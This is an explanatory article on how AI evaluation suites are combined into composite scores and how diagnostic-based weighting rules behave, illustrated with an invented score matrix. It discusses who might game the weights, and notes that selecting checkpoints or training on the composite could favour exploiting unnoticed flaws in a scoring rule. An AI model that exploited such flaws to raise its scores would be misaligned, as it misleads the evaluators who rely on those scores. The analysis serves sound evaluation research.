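# Weighting a suite of AI evaluations by automated diagnostic scores, and whether the weights can be gamed

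## How several AI evaluations become one score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's attempts. The tasks may be a thousand multiple-choice questions, or faulty software that the model has to repair. The definition in *BetterBench*, a 2024 review of benchmark quality by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, also requires that a community of researchers adopt the test as a shared way of comparing methods. No single benchmark covers everything a language model does, so organisations that compare models run several. The benchmarks they combine into one assessment form a suite, and the single number each model gets from the suite is its composite score.

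Combining several benchmark scores into one requires deciding how much each benchmark counts. The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. People can choose the weights, give every benchmark the same weight, or use a formula that sets the weights from statistics about the benchmarks, such as how far apart each one places strong and weak models.

### What a single number is for

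The simplest use of a single score is to rank models. Someone choosing among dozens of models wants an order, and nine separate results per model do not give one. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks language models, presents its Intelligence Index as a combined measure for comparing them, but cautions that it may not suit every purpose.

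Tracking progress over years is harder because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models' scores become too close together for the test to rank them reliably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the ECI, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale so that models can be compared over periods in which single benchmarks saturate.

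There is little public evidence about how composite scores affect release decisions, where the stakes are highest. Reuel and colleagues observe that developers use benchmarks to compare models at launch, and that policy initiatives, including Article 51 of the EU AI Act, also draw on them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call evaluations the primary evidence for deploying generative AI in high-stakes fields. Both remarks concern benchmarks in general rather than composites. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adapted Epoch's code for internal use and runs it on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. This account is second-hand and gives no indication of how much the results affect any launch. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis also announced a composite for safety testing,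 the Safety Index, which combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

### The score matrix

Take an invented suite of four benchmarks and four models. K is a knowledge quiz and M a mathematics test. G is a coding task in which the model works as an agent, carrying out many steps with software tools, and S is a safety test. Higher is better throughout. Set out with one row per benchmark and one column per model, the results make a score matrix:

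| Benchmark | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (knowledge quiz) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| M (mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| G (coding agent task) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| S (safety test) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Each cell in a score matrix is usually already an average. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) starts with a more detailed table, which holds a 1 or a 0 for every model on every question. Averaging over the questions gives a model's accuracy, and accuracies fill many of the cells of a real score matrix. Because plain accuracy weights every question equally, a good deal of weighting has already happened before anyone combines benchmarks.

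In a real matrix, the score in a cell can also depend on who ran the test. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), the write-up of a Stanford University leaderboard, compares its results with other people's on MMLU-Pro, a quiz across academic and professional subjects. For one model, Qwen2.5 72B, it reports 0.553, while the Open LLM Leaderboard reported 0.514 and the benchmark's own leaderboard 0.716. Anyone filling in the matrix has to choose among such figures or rerun every test.

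Many matrices are also missing scores, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark. A plain average then makes a model tested only on the easy half of the suite look better than it is.

### Normalisation

Scores must be normalised, or put on the same scale, before they can be added up. This can be very simple. WildBench, a test of conversation in the Stanford suite, gives marks from 1 to 10, so Xu and colleagues map 1 to 0 and 10 to 1. Scores also have to be reversed when lower is better. The hallucination rate measures how readily a model gives false answers, so Artificial Analysis counts 1 minus that rate.

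Converting a rating to a score between 0 and 1 takes more of a decision, because ratings have no natural maximum. AA-Briefcase, one of the benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, produces an Elo rating, which is estimated from wins and losses in paired comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.50. The benchmark has a weight of 15%, so 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the 100-point index. With a divisor of 1,000, they would be worth twice as much, even though the official weight would still be 15%. The firm reserves the right to change these constants as models improve.

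Choosing a scale therefore partly sets the weights. One common method rescales each row so that its worst model scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the invented matrix, the 0.03 gap between A and D on the quiz would then count as much as the 0.45 gap between them on mathematics.

Another option is to replace scores with ranks, as the Stanford group did in its earlier leaderboards. These used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues dropped it because it depends on which models are in the comparison and because tiny changes in a score can reverse a rank. Both faults show up in the invented matrix, where D has a mean win rate of 0.75 and C has 0.67. Adding two models that score 0.55 on safety and below A on everything else raises C to 0.80 and leaves D at 0.75, so C takes the lead even though neither C's nor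 D's scores have changed. With only the original four models, raising C's quiz score from 0.92 to 0.935 also puts C ahead, by 0.75 to 0.67, although it adds less than 0.004 to C's average score.

### Three sources of weights

With normalised scores in hand, the composite of a model is a weighted sum:

composite = w_K × K + w_M × M + w_G × G + w_S × S

where the four weights add up to 1. These are nominal weights, the numbers that somebody writes into the formula. The share of the variation in the composite that a benchmark in fact accounts for, its effective weight, can be quite different.

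With **equal weights**, each benchmark counts for a quarter of the score. Model A then scores (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.550, B scores 0.590, C 0.693 and D 0.708. D ranks first despite having the worst safety result of the four. It scores 0.20 lower than C on the safety test but a total of 0.26 higher on the other three, and averaging lets those gains offset the safety loss.

For Stanford's leaderboard, Xu and colleagues ranked 22 models by their mean score over five benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. They attribute Gemini's lead mainly to the mathematics test; Claude was best at both general knowledge and reasoning. The 0.005 margin therefore depends heavily on mathematics making up a fifth of the total. Those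 results date from March 2025, and the software behind the leaderboard went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

Equal weighting still depends on an earlier decision about which benchmarks to include, since any benchmark left out gets a weight of zero. Xu and colleagues picked one benchmark per capability, based on whether the best models had saturated it, how recent and clear it was, and how widely it was used.

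Under **expert judgement**, people who know the field set the weights. In version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, current from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The nine benchmarks within those categories have different weights. FrontierCode 2.0, a test of making changes to real open-source software, has 15%, while AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, has 5%. The firm began 2026 with four equally weighted categories, raised the weight of agentic tasks to 34% in June and lowered it to 30% in September. In October it returned to four equal weights but redefined the categories.

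Such judgements can rest on data about the world. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks. The finance index gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Those percentages could not be computed from a score matrix, because it contains no information about the tasks people do in finance.

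Weights can be computed from diagnostics, which are statistics about a benchmark rather than a model and require no expert opinion. A crude example is the range of scores in each row. The four invented models' scores span 0.03 on the quiz and 0.45 on the mathematics test, so a rule that rewarded spread would give the quiz almost no weight.

Epoch's index is the best-known composite of this family, though it weights benchmarks indirectly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope from benchmark results alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls this "difficulty-based task weighting". The technical paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), adapts the approach from educational testing. Because the method links benchmarks through the models they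 have in common, it can also handle missing scores. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index in October 2026, modelled on Epoch's, to track capability over time. According to the report, the firm kept its hand-weighted index for comparing current models.

In the invented matrix, the choice of weights changes which model ranks first. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, D leads until the safety test's weight reaches about 30%. C leads from there to about 69%, and above that A leads, although it is the weakest model on every other test. At a safety weight of 40%, which a cautious panel might well choose, C scores 0.694 and D scores 0.666.

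### The case for letting a formula decide

Expert review takes a lot of labour. For *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people to develop 46 criteria, then had at least two authors score each of 24 benchmarks by hand and agree on a result. Their scores are not weights, but a panel that wanted well-founded weights would have to do similar work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) requires similar labour from a panel of named experts, who grade AI companies. Its evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026, so anything later has to wait for the next edition. A formula needs no panel and takes almost no work to run once the scores are in.

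Automated weighting is also reproducible, whereas nobody can rerun a committee's discussion. Two people who apply the same rule to the same matrix get the same weights, up to the small random error of some fitting methods, and outsiders can check Epoch's weights because it publishes its code. This matters most when the result is unwelcome, since a developer whose model has dropped in the ranking can at least see that nobody chose the weights with that model in mind.

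The two indexes also differ in their pace of change. Epoch periodically adds new results and redoes the whole fit, so a benchmark's influence shifts as models improve. Artificial Analysis has to notice that a test is outdated, debate a replacement and publish a new version, which it did repeatedly in 2026.

These advantages are real, but they are procedural, and a reproducible rule can still be wrong every time it is applied. Automation also doesn't remove judgement, because people still choose the diagnostics, the formula, and which benchmarks and models enter the matrix. Epoch AI fairly describes its difficulty estimates as "not set by hand", but its staff choose which benchmarks to collect.

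### Who might game the weights

Judging a weighting scheme means asking whether its weights are right when nobody reacts to them, and what happens when somebody does. A scheme can do well on one question and badly on the other. If the weights favor the benchmarks that are most informative today, every developer can also see where an extra point would raise their overall score most. Gaming here means any action that raises a score, a rank or a weight without the improvement it is meant to reflect.

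Model developers have the most obvious motive to game the score, since a high ranking helps sell their models. They can concentrate on the heavily weighted tests, and they have some control over which models and results enter the matrix. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said it was adding private test sets, whose questions or answers developers cannot see, "to prevent gaming". Private tests then rose from 40% to 45% of its index's weight, and IT之家 puts the figure for version 5 at 60%.

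Benchmark authors could also gain from gaming the weights, though this is less obvious. A large weight brings a benchmark attention and users, and if a formula sets the weights, an author can design the benchmark to suit the formula. Some authors may also have a commercial interest in the weight. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, and Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of its own index. This is not evidence that either firm has gamed the weights.

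The remaining candidate is the selection process during training. Developers save many versions of a model and have to pick one. If they pick the version with the highest composite score, or use the composite as the reward in training, selection will favour whatever raises the score, even if nobody intends to cheat. That includes exploiting flaws in a scoring rule that no one at the company has noticed.

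## The diagnostic statistics and what each can see

A formula that sets weights without experts must rely on statistics about the benchmarks. Some can be computed from the score matrix alone. Others require the models' answers to individual questions, repeated runs of one model, or the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Schemes such as the Benchmark Health Index combine several of these statistics. Each statistic can indicate a real weakness in a test, but harmless circumstances can often produce the same value.

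### Discrimination

Discrimination is how clearly a benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. The obvious measure is the standard deviation of the benchmark's row in the score matrix, which is roughly how far a model's score typically is from the average. In the invented suite, it is 0.011 for the knowledge quiz K, 0.168 for the mathematics test M, 0.170 for the coding task G and 0.112 for the safety test S. M spreads the four models 15 times as widely as K does.

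Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, refine this measure. They ran 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and gave each benchmark a Discriminability Score:

discriminability = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 0.02 apart)

The square-root term lowers the score when gaps are too small to matter. On K, only A and D are more than 0.02 apart. That is one pair in six, and the square root of one sixth is 0.41, so K scores 0.012 × 0.41 = 0.005. M scores 0.32, G 0.38 and S 0.17. Qian and colleagues regard values above 0.4 as good and values below 0.2 as minimal. Among their real benchmarks, AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, scored 0.74, and ARC, a set of science questions, scored 0.11.

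Dividing by the mean favours hard tests. ARC's scores ran from 56% to 95%, and those of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, ran from 9% to 40%. ARC's span is wider, at 39 points to SuperGPQA's 31, but SuperGPQA's discriminability is three times as high, at 0.34, mainly because its average score is so low. Discriminability also depends on whether a test counts successes or failures. If S reported the share of unsafe answers instead of safe ones, the gaps between the four models would stay the same, but the mean would fall from 0.65 to 0.35 and discriminability would rise from 0.17 to 0.32, level with M's.

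The 0.02 threshold is also the same however long the test is. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 0.033 and any difference between two models counts as meaningful. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 0.09. Its score would typically change by that much with a different draw of questions, so some of AIME's large spread may be luck.

Contamination is harder to detect because a wide spread in model scores looks the same whatever caused it. If the questions had been in half the models' training data, the benchmark would separate those models very clearly from the rest and get a high diagnostic score.

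### Agreement with other benchmarks

A benchmark's peer agreement is how closely its ranking of models matches the rankings of the other benchmarks in its domain. Qian and colleagues measure it as the benchmark's average Kendall's tau with those other benchmarks. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, and it runs from −1 to 1.

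In the invented suite, K, M and G all rank the models A, B, C, D from worst to best, so tau between any two of them is 1. S agrees with them on only one of the six pairs (it also puts C above B), so its tau with each of them is 1/6 − 5/6 = −0.67. Averaged over all three peers, S gets −0.67 and each of the others gets 0.44. Without S they would each get 1, so one benchmark that ranks the models differently can lower the scores of all the others.

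Fourteen of the 15 real benchmarks had a peer agreement between 0.65 and 0.79. The exception was AIME 2024, at 0.52. It still had the highest overall quality score in the study, because that score gives peer agreement a weight of only 0.3 and AIME did well on everything else. Having only 30 questions could account for both its low agreement and part of the wide spread.

Agreement between benchmarks can't reveal an error they share. If all the mathematics tests in a group had leaked into training data, or all rewarded the same guessing trick, they would agree very well. A copy of an existing benchmark under a new name would also score very well on agreement. Qian and colleagues concede that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks may be circular. They respond by choosing widely adopted benchmarks, averaging over several, and adding two metrics that don't refer to other benchmarks. This reduces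 the problem, but wide adoption is weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Questions that only the weaker model gets right

The remaining metric in *Benchmark²*, Capability Alignment Deviation, works on single questions. It compares models of the same family, meaning versions of one design in different sizes, and assumes that the larger version is the stronger. An inversion occurs when the larger model fails a question that the smaller one passes. With r as the share of comparisons that are inversions, the score is

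alignment = exp(−12 × r)

so a benchmark without inversions gets 1. SIQA, a test of social common sense, scored 0.23, which corresponds to inversions in about 12% of comparisons. ARC scored 0.87, or about 1%.

An inversion, where the smaller model gets a question right and the larger one gets it wrong, can expose a wrong answer key. The larger model may have answered correctly and been marked wrong, while the smaller one gave the same wrong answer as the key. But inversions are rare on very hard tests, where the smaller model solves almost nothing, and on very easy ones, where the larger model hardly ever fails. Both kinds of test therefore score high on this statistic whatever the quality of their questions. AIME 2024 scored a perfect 1.00 with the Llama family, but the smaller Llama model averaged only 13% across the five mathematics benchmarks, so there were probably few chances for an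 inversion.

The assumption about size also causes problems. If larger models really do behave worse on a task, this metric would mark the task as defective, even though a safety evaluator would very much want to know about that behavior.

To test their metrics, Qian and colleagues kept the roughly 35% of questions that did best on discriminability and inversions. The shortened benchmarks ranked the models almost as the full ones did, with a tau of 0.93, but a random selection of questions reached 0.91 ± 0.04. Stability improved more clearly. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the rankings from the shortened benchmarks agreed with one another at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for the full benchmarks.

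### Saturation

A benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones and still fail to rank the leaders. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, therefore look only at the top five scores on a leaderboard. Their Saturation Index compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ with the gap that chance could produce on a test of n questions:

expected noise = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

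saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / expected noise)²)

The index is close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The expected noise is 3.4 percentage points, so the gap is 0.30 times the noise and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the leaders were 11.4 points apart and the index is 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high.

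That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, but this one divides by the square root of n, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The 500 problems of MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. With the usual formula, the benchmark's index would be 0.14, which is low on the study's own scale. Similarly, if the invented quiz K had 400 questions, its index over the four models would be 0.89 with the square root and 0.10 without it.

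Akhtar and colleagues checked this sensitivity. Switching to the usual formula kept only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands, and using the top three models instead of five kept 48% in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore a reasonable way to sort benchmarks from least to most saturated, but a weighting formula that used its actual values would depend on an arbitrary setting.

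The study found that a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The link between saturation and the number of questions is partly automatic, because that number is in the formula for saturation. Private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets.

The formula doesn't measure how close the leading models are to the maximum score. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this "stagnation" and use "saturation" only for scores near the maximum, but the index doesn't distinguish the two. The leading models may share a weakness that the next generation will overcome, or the test may contain faulty items that no model can pass.

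When scores are near the ceiling, a high index may be a good result, because developers want every leading model to pass a safety test. A formula that cuts the weight of saturated benchmarks would make the test count for less just when the leading models pass it. If a new model then failed the test badly, the index would not change, because that model would not be among the top five.

### Noise

The Saturation Index estimates noise from the number of questions alone, but scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices. They also drift between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The three leaderboards that reported different MMLU-Pro scores for one model show how much the test procedure can matter.

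*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares a benchmark's signal with its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score across its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. In tests on 30 benchmarks and 375 models with publicly downloadable parameters, benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable guides when developers use small trial models to choose between designs.

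A test with a narrow spread of scores can still be informative if it measures precisely enough. Suppose K's scores vary by only 0.001 from one checkpoint to the next, while those of the coding task G vary by 0.15. The gap between A and D is then 30 times the noise on K and three times the noise on G. K would rank the four models far more reliably, even though its standard deviation across the models is a fifteenth of G's.

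Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints of commercial models, so they would have to rerun the tests on those models, which costs money. Variation between checkpoints also doesn't show the effect of prompt wording. A benchmark can be steady throughout training and still rank the models differently when somebody rewords the instructions. The signal-to-noise ratio also misses errors that repeat every time. If an automatic grader always prefers longer answers, the benchmark will have a high signal-to-noise ratio because it reliably separates long-winded models from terse ones.

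### Evenness across subdomains

A benchmark's score may also hide differences within the benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a statistic called Harmony for how well the average represents all the topics in a test. They first sort the questions into k clusters, grouping questions for which the model spreads its probabilities over possible words in a similar way. Each cluster then gets a mass:

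mass = share of questions × exp(−((cluster accuracy − overall accuracy) / b)²)

After rescaling the masses p so that they add up to 1, they compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is divided:

Harmony = −Σ p log p / log k

The statistic is 1 when all masses are equal and falls towards 0 as one cluster dominates. ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, was a notable case among the 19 multiple-choice benchmarks studied with 36 models. Its biology questions overwhelmed those on physics, chemistry and geography, so a model good only at biology could beat a more rounded one. The statistic closely tracked the true value in trial benchmarks where Uzunoğlu and colleagues had set the imbalance themselves.

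They also removed questions that were too similar to one another. Accuracy shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony and stayed stable on those with high Harmony. However, their rule removed up to half of the questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks and as few as 5% from the high-Harmony ones, and that difference alone would produce some of the contrast in accuracy.

A more basic weakness is that Harmony can reach its maximum even when a model's scores differ widely between topics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues motivate the formula with a biology test on which a model gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, so the average describes neither. If the test consists of those two topics in equal parts, both lie 20 points from the average, so their masses are equal and Harmony takes its maximum value of 1. The width b also grows with the typical gap between topics, so doubling every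 gap usually leaves the result unchanged. Harmony mostly detects topics that are too large or that stand out from the rest.

It also requires the model's full probabilities over words, which outsiders can generally get only for open-weight models. A test whose questions have all leaked could look perfectly harmonious, because the model would do equally well on every topic.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, their answers or close paraphrases got into a model's training data. Searching the data for exact copies misses paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't search it at all. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

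In their set-up one copy of a model, the router, passes each question to a second copy, the worker, which sees only the router's text. In the clean condition a single router passes the question on as completely as it can. In the noisy condition one or more routers each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material. The statistic is a simple difference:

gain = score in the noisy condition − score in the clean condition

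Damaging the questions should not raise a model's score. Song and colleagues interpret a persistent rise as a sign that the fragments together resemble something in the training data and cause the model to recall it. They found such gains in many of the models they tested on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark, and the size of the gain varied by model. Because each gain is specific to one model on one test, a diagnostic for the benchmark would have to average the gains over models.

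A positive gain can have other causes. The clean condition always has one router, while the noisy condition can have several. If the single router leaves out something important, several rewritten versions may together restore it. Giving the clean condition the same number of routers would have made the comparison fairer. Chance can also produce a gain. A model that scores 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, although using the same questions in both conditions reduces the error in the difference between them.

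The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that has memorised the exact wording of a question should do best when the wording is intact, so noise would lower its score and a badly contaminated benchmark would look clean.

### Statistics on single questions

Developers of educational and psychological tests have long examined their tests question by question, or item by item. Three statistics do much of the work:

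- **Item difficulty** is the average share of the marks that test-takers earn on a question. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier question.
- **Item-total correlation** is the correlation between success on one question and the score on the rest of the test.
- **Internal consistency** is the degree to which all the questions rise and fall together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for k questions is k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score). The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

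Suppose that C and D solve one question of the mathematics test M while A and B fail it. Its difficulty is 0.50, and success on it correlates with the M scores at 0.89. Suppose that only A, the weakest model, solves another question. Its difficulty is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.77, which is a good reason to check the answer key. Jiang and colleagues recommend this kind of check for AI benchmarks. They describe how exam developers try out questions on a sample of people, revise or replace questions that perform poorly, and keep monitoring the statistics because a sudden shift may mean that a question has leaked.

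All of this needs a table of every model's result on every question, but leaderboards mostly publish averages. Jiang and colleagues have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect the missing data. Developers of private tests have a reason to withhold their questions, since published questions can end up in training data. But the three statistics require only a record of which questions each model got right or wrong, so a developer could release that without the questions themselves.

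An audit of MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, shows the benefit of such data. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models. They split the models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of each question separately in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992, so the test is extremely reliable by that standard, although the many closely related models in the sample helped raise the correlation.

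It still doesn't measure a single ability. Paquin and Jain estimated one ability for the science and mathematics subjects and another for all the others. The two correlated at 0.965, yet treating them as separate predicted unseen answers better than assuming one general ability. Because 78% of the questions fall outside science and mathematics, someone who picked the 50 best models for technical work by overall score would miss about 22% of the models that belonged on the list. A very high correlation between two tests therefore doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other.

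### A bad test, or a test of something else

The safety test S correlates with K and M at −0.80 and with G at −0.79. An exam developer would probably delete a question that correlated so negatively with the others. Treating the four benchmarks as four exam questions gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.03, and removing S raises it to 0.79. A rule that maximised internal consistency would therefore remove the only safety test in the suite.

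Deleting a question whose results don't match the others makes sense in an exam meant to measure one thing. But whoever put S into this suite presumably wanted to measure something that K, M and G leave out, in which case it isn't a defect that S's results differ from theirs.

The negative correlation could have several causes. It might be chance, because with only four models a random ranking would disagree with the others at least this strongly one time in six. More models and repeated runs would settle that. The scoring might be faulty, which item-total correlations within S could help reveal. Model A might look safe because it is too weak to carry out harmful requests, and testing it on harmless requests of the same difficulty would show whether it is. Or the more capable models might really be less safe, in which case S would be the most valuable row in the matrix, because it contains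 information that no other row does, whereas K only repeats the ranking that M and G already give.

The score matrix isn't enough to tell these cases apart. It shows only that S does not measure what the other three tests measure. Cutting the weight of S for this reason assumes, without evidence, that the test is bad. Calculating peer agreement only within a domain, as Qian and colleagues do, avoids that mistake, but S is the only safety test here and so has no peers. Its weight has to come from some other source, such as a second safety test or a human decision.

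The same ambiguity affects the other diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | Data it needs | What a high value suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability | Score matrix | The test separates strong from weak models | Some models saw the questions in training; the average score is low; the test is short |
| Peer agreement | Rankings from several benchmarks | The test measures the same ability as its peers | The peers share a leak or a bias; one test copies another |
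| Capability Alignment Deviation | Marks per question for several sizes of a model | The questions are sound | Small models solve almost nothing, or large ones almost never fail |
| Saturation Index | Top five scores and number of questions | The test can no longer rank the leaders | The leaders have mastered the task; faulty items hold them all back; the test is short |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Scores from several checkpoints or runs | Differences between models are repeatable | The grader makes the same error every time; one model is very weak |
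| Harmony | Marks per question and word probabilities | The average represents every topic | Large gaps lie evenly on both sides of the average; all topics leaked equally |
| Contamination gain | New runs on altered questions | The model met test material in training | Several rewrites restore what a single router lost; chance |
| Item difficulty | Marks per question | The question is easy | The question leaked, or its wording gives the answer away |
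| Item-total correlation | Marks per question | The question measures what the rest of the test measures | The question shares a bias with the rest |
| Internal consistency | Marks per question | The questions measure one ability | Many questions are near-duplicates; the test mixes two closely related abilities |

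## Turning diagnostic scores into weights

A diagnostic gives each benchmark a number, and a rule turns those numbers into weights that add up to 1. On the invented matrix, the rules below give the safety test S anything from a negative weight to half of the total, and the choice of rule changes which model leads.

### Weights proportional to a quality score

The most direct rule takes a quality score q for each benchmark and divides it by the sum of all the quality scores:

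w_b = q_b / (q_K + q_M + q_G + q_S)

This example uses the Discriminability Score of Qian and colleagues as q. The scores were 0.005 for the knowledge quiz K, 0.32 for the mathematics test M, 0.38 for the coding task G and 0.17 for S, which give weights of about 0.01, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.20. Model D leads with a composite of 0.659, against 0.600 for C.

Dividing each quality score by the sum of the scores assumes that a score of 0.4 is worth twice as much as one of 0.2. Few diagnostics justify this assumption. The Saturation Index, for example, ranks benchmarks fairly reliably, but its values depend on an arbitrary setting, so proportional weights would too.

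Most schemes also have several diagnostics to merge before they get a single q. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating tests of safety, security and privacy, takes the harmonic mean of stability (whether regenerated versions of a test rank the models in the same way) and discrimination:

Q = 2 × stability × discrimination / (stability + discrimination)

The harmonic mean gives a benchmark with a stability of 0.9 and a discrimination of 0.1 a score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.50, so one very good property cannot make up for a very bad one. The paper also names validity, meaning that the questions measure what they should, as a requirement for a good benchmark, but Q includes only stability and discrimination. To pick questions for the final test, the framework adds up scores for difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty. Its designers set the weights by hand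 and gave separability the highest, 5.0.

### Weights from the spread of scores

Standard-deviation weighting skips the separate quality score. With σ_b as the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores across the models,

w_b = σ_b / (sum of all the σ)

The four standard deviations are 0.011, 0.168, 0.170 and 0.112, which add up to 0.460. K therefore gets a weight of 0.02, M 0.36, G 0.37 and S 0.24. D leads with 0.657 and C follows with 0.614.

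On raw scores, this counts the spread twice. M's scores vary 15 times as much as K's, so M already moves the composite 15 times as much under equal weights. Weighting M 15 times as heavily as K raises that ratio to 225 to 1, which leaves K with almost no influence on the composite.

Entropy weighting measures spread differently. It first divides each model's score by the total of the row, so that the row becomes a set of shares p that add up to 1. It then computes how even the shares are, for n models, and rewards unevenness:

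E_b = −Σ p log p / log n

w_b = (1 − E_b) / (sum of all the 1 − E)

If every model had the same score on a benchmark, E would be 1 and the benchmark would get no weight. K comes very close, with an E of 0.99995, so its weight is 0.0005. M has an E of 0.962 and a weight of 0.36, G has an E of 0.944 and a weight of 0.54, and S has an E of 0.989 and a weight of 0.10. With these weights, D leads by 0.671 to 0.584.

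These weights are more extreme than the standard-deviation weights because 1 − E is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. A low average therefore raises a benchmark's weight, as it does with discriminability, but more strongly. Counting failures instead of successes can also raise the weight. If S reported the share of unsafe answers, its weight would rise from 0.10 to 0.29.

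### Weights from the noise in each score

Inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to benchmarks with less measurement error. With v_b as the variance of that error,

w_b = (1 / v_b) / (sum of all the 1 / v)

Statisticians use this rule to combine several measurements of one quantity, because it gives the combined figure with the least noise. The justification fails when the benchmarks measure different things.

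For a test scored as right or wrong, a model with accuracy p on n questions has an error variance of p(1 − p)/n. If all four invented tests have the same number of questions, their relative weights depend only on p(1 − p). Averaged over the four models, this is 0.078 for K and between 0.215 and 0.221 for the others, so weighting by inverse variance gives K a weight of 0.48 and each of the others about 0.17. D still leads, but only by 0.776 to 0.764.

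So the quiz gets the largest weight in the suite, even though it hardly separates the models. Scores near the ceiling have little room to vary by chance, and the formula counts that as precision. Short tests also get much less weight. If G had 50 tasks and the others 400 questions each, G's weight would fall to 0.03. Coding agent tasks are expensive to run, so a rule like this could easily give low weights to the tests that take the most effort to build.

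It's also easy to put the wrong variance into the formula. K's scores barely vary across the four models, so weighting by the inverse of that variance would give K 98% of the weight. A signal-to-noise ratio avoids both problems because it compares the differences between models with the error.

### Weights from agreement

Peer agreement can serve as a quality score, but it can be negative. K, M and G each have an average Kendall's tau of 0.44 with the other benchmarks, and S has −0.67. The usual fix is to set negative values to zero, which gives K, M and G a third of the weight each and drops S from the suite. D then leads by 0.777 to 0.690. Another fix is to map the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1, which leaves S with a weight of 0.07, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between the two.

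The first principal component also gives higher weights to benchmarks that agree with each other. It is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models, subject to the squared weights adding to 1. Analysts normally standardise each benchmark's row first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark doesn't get a larger weight just because its scores are more spread out. On the invented matrix, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation in the standardised scores. Its weights are 0.51 each for K, M and G and −0.46 for S.

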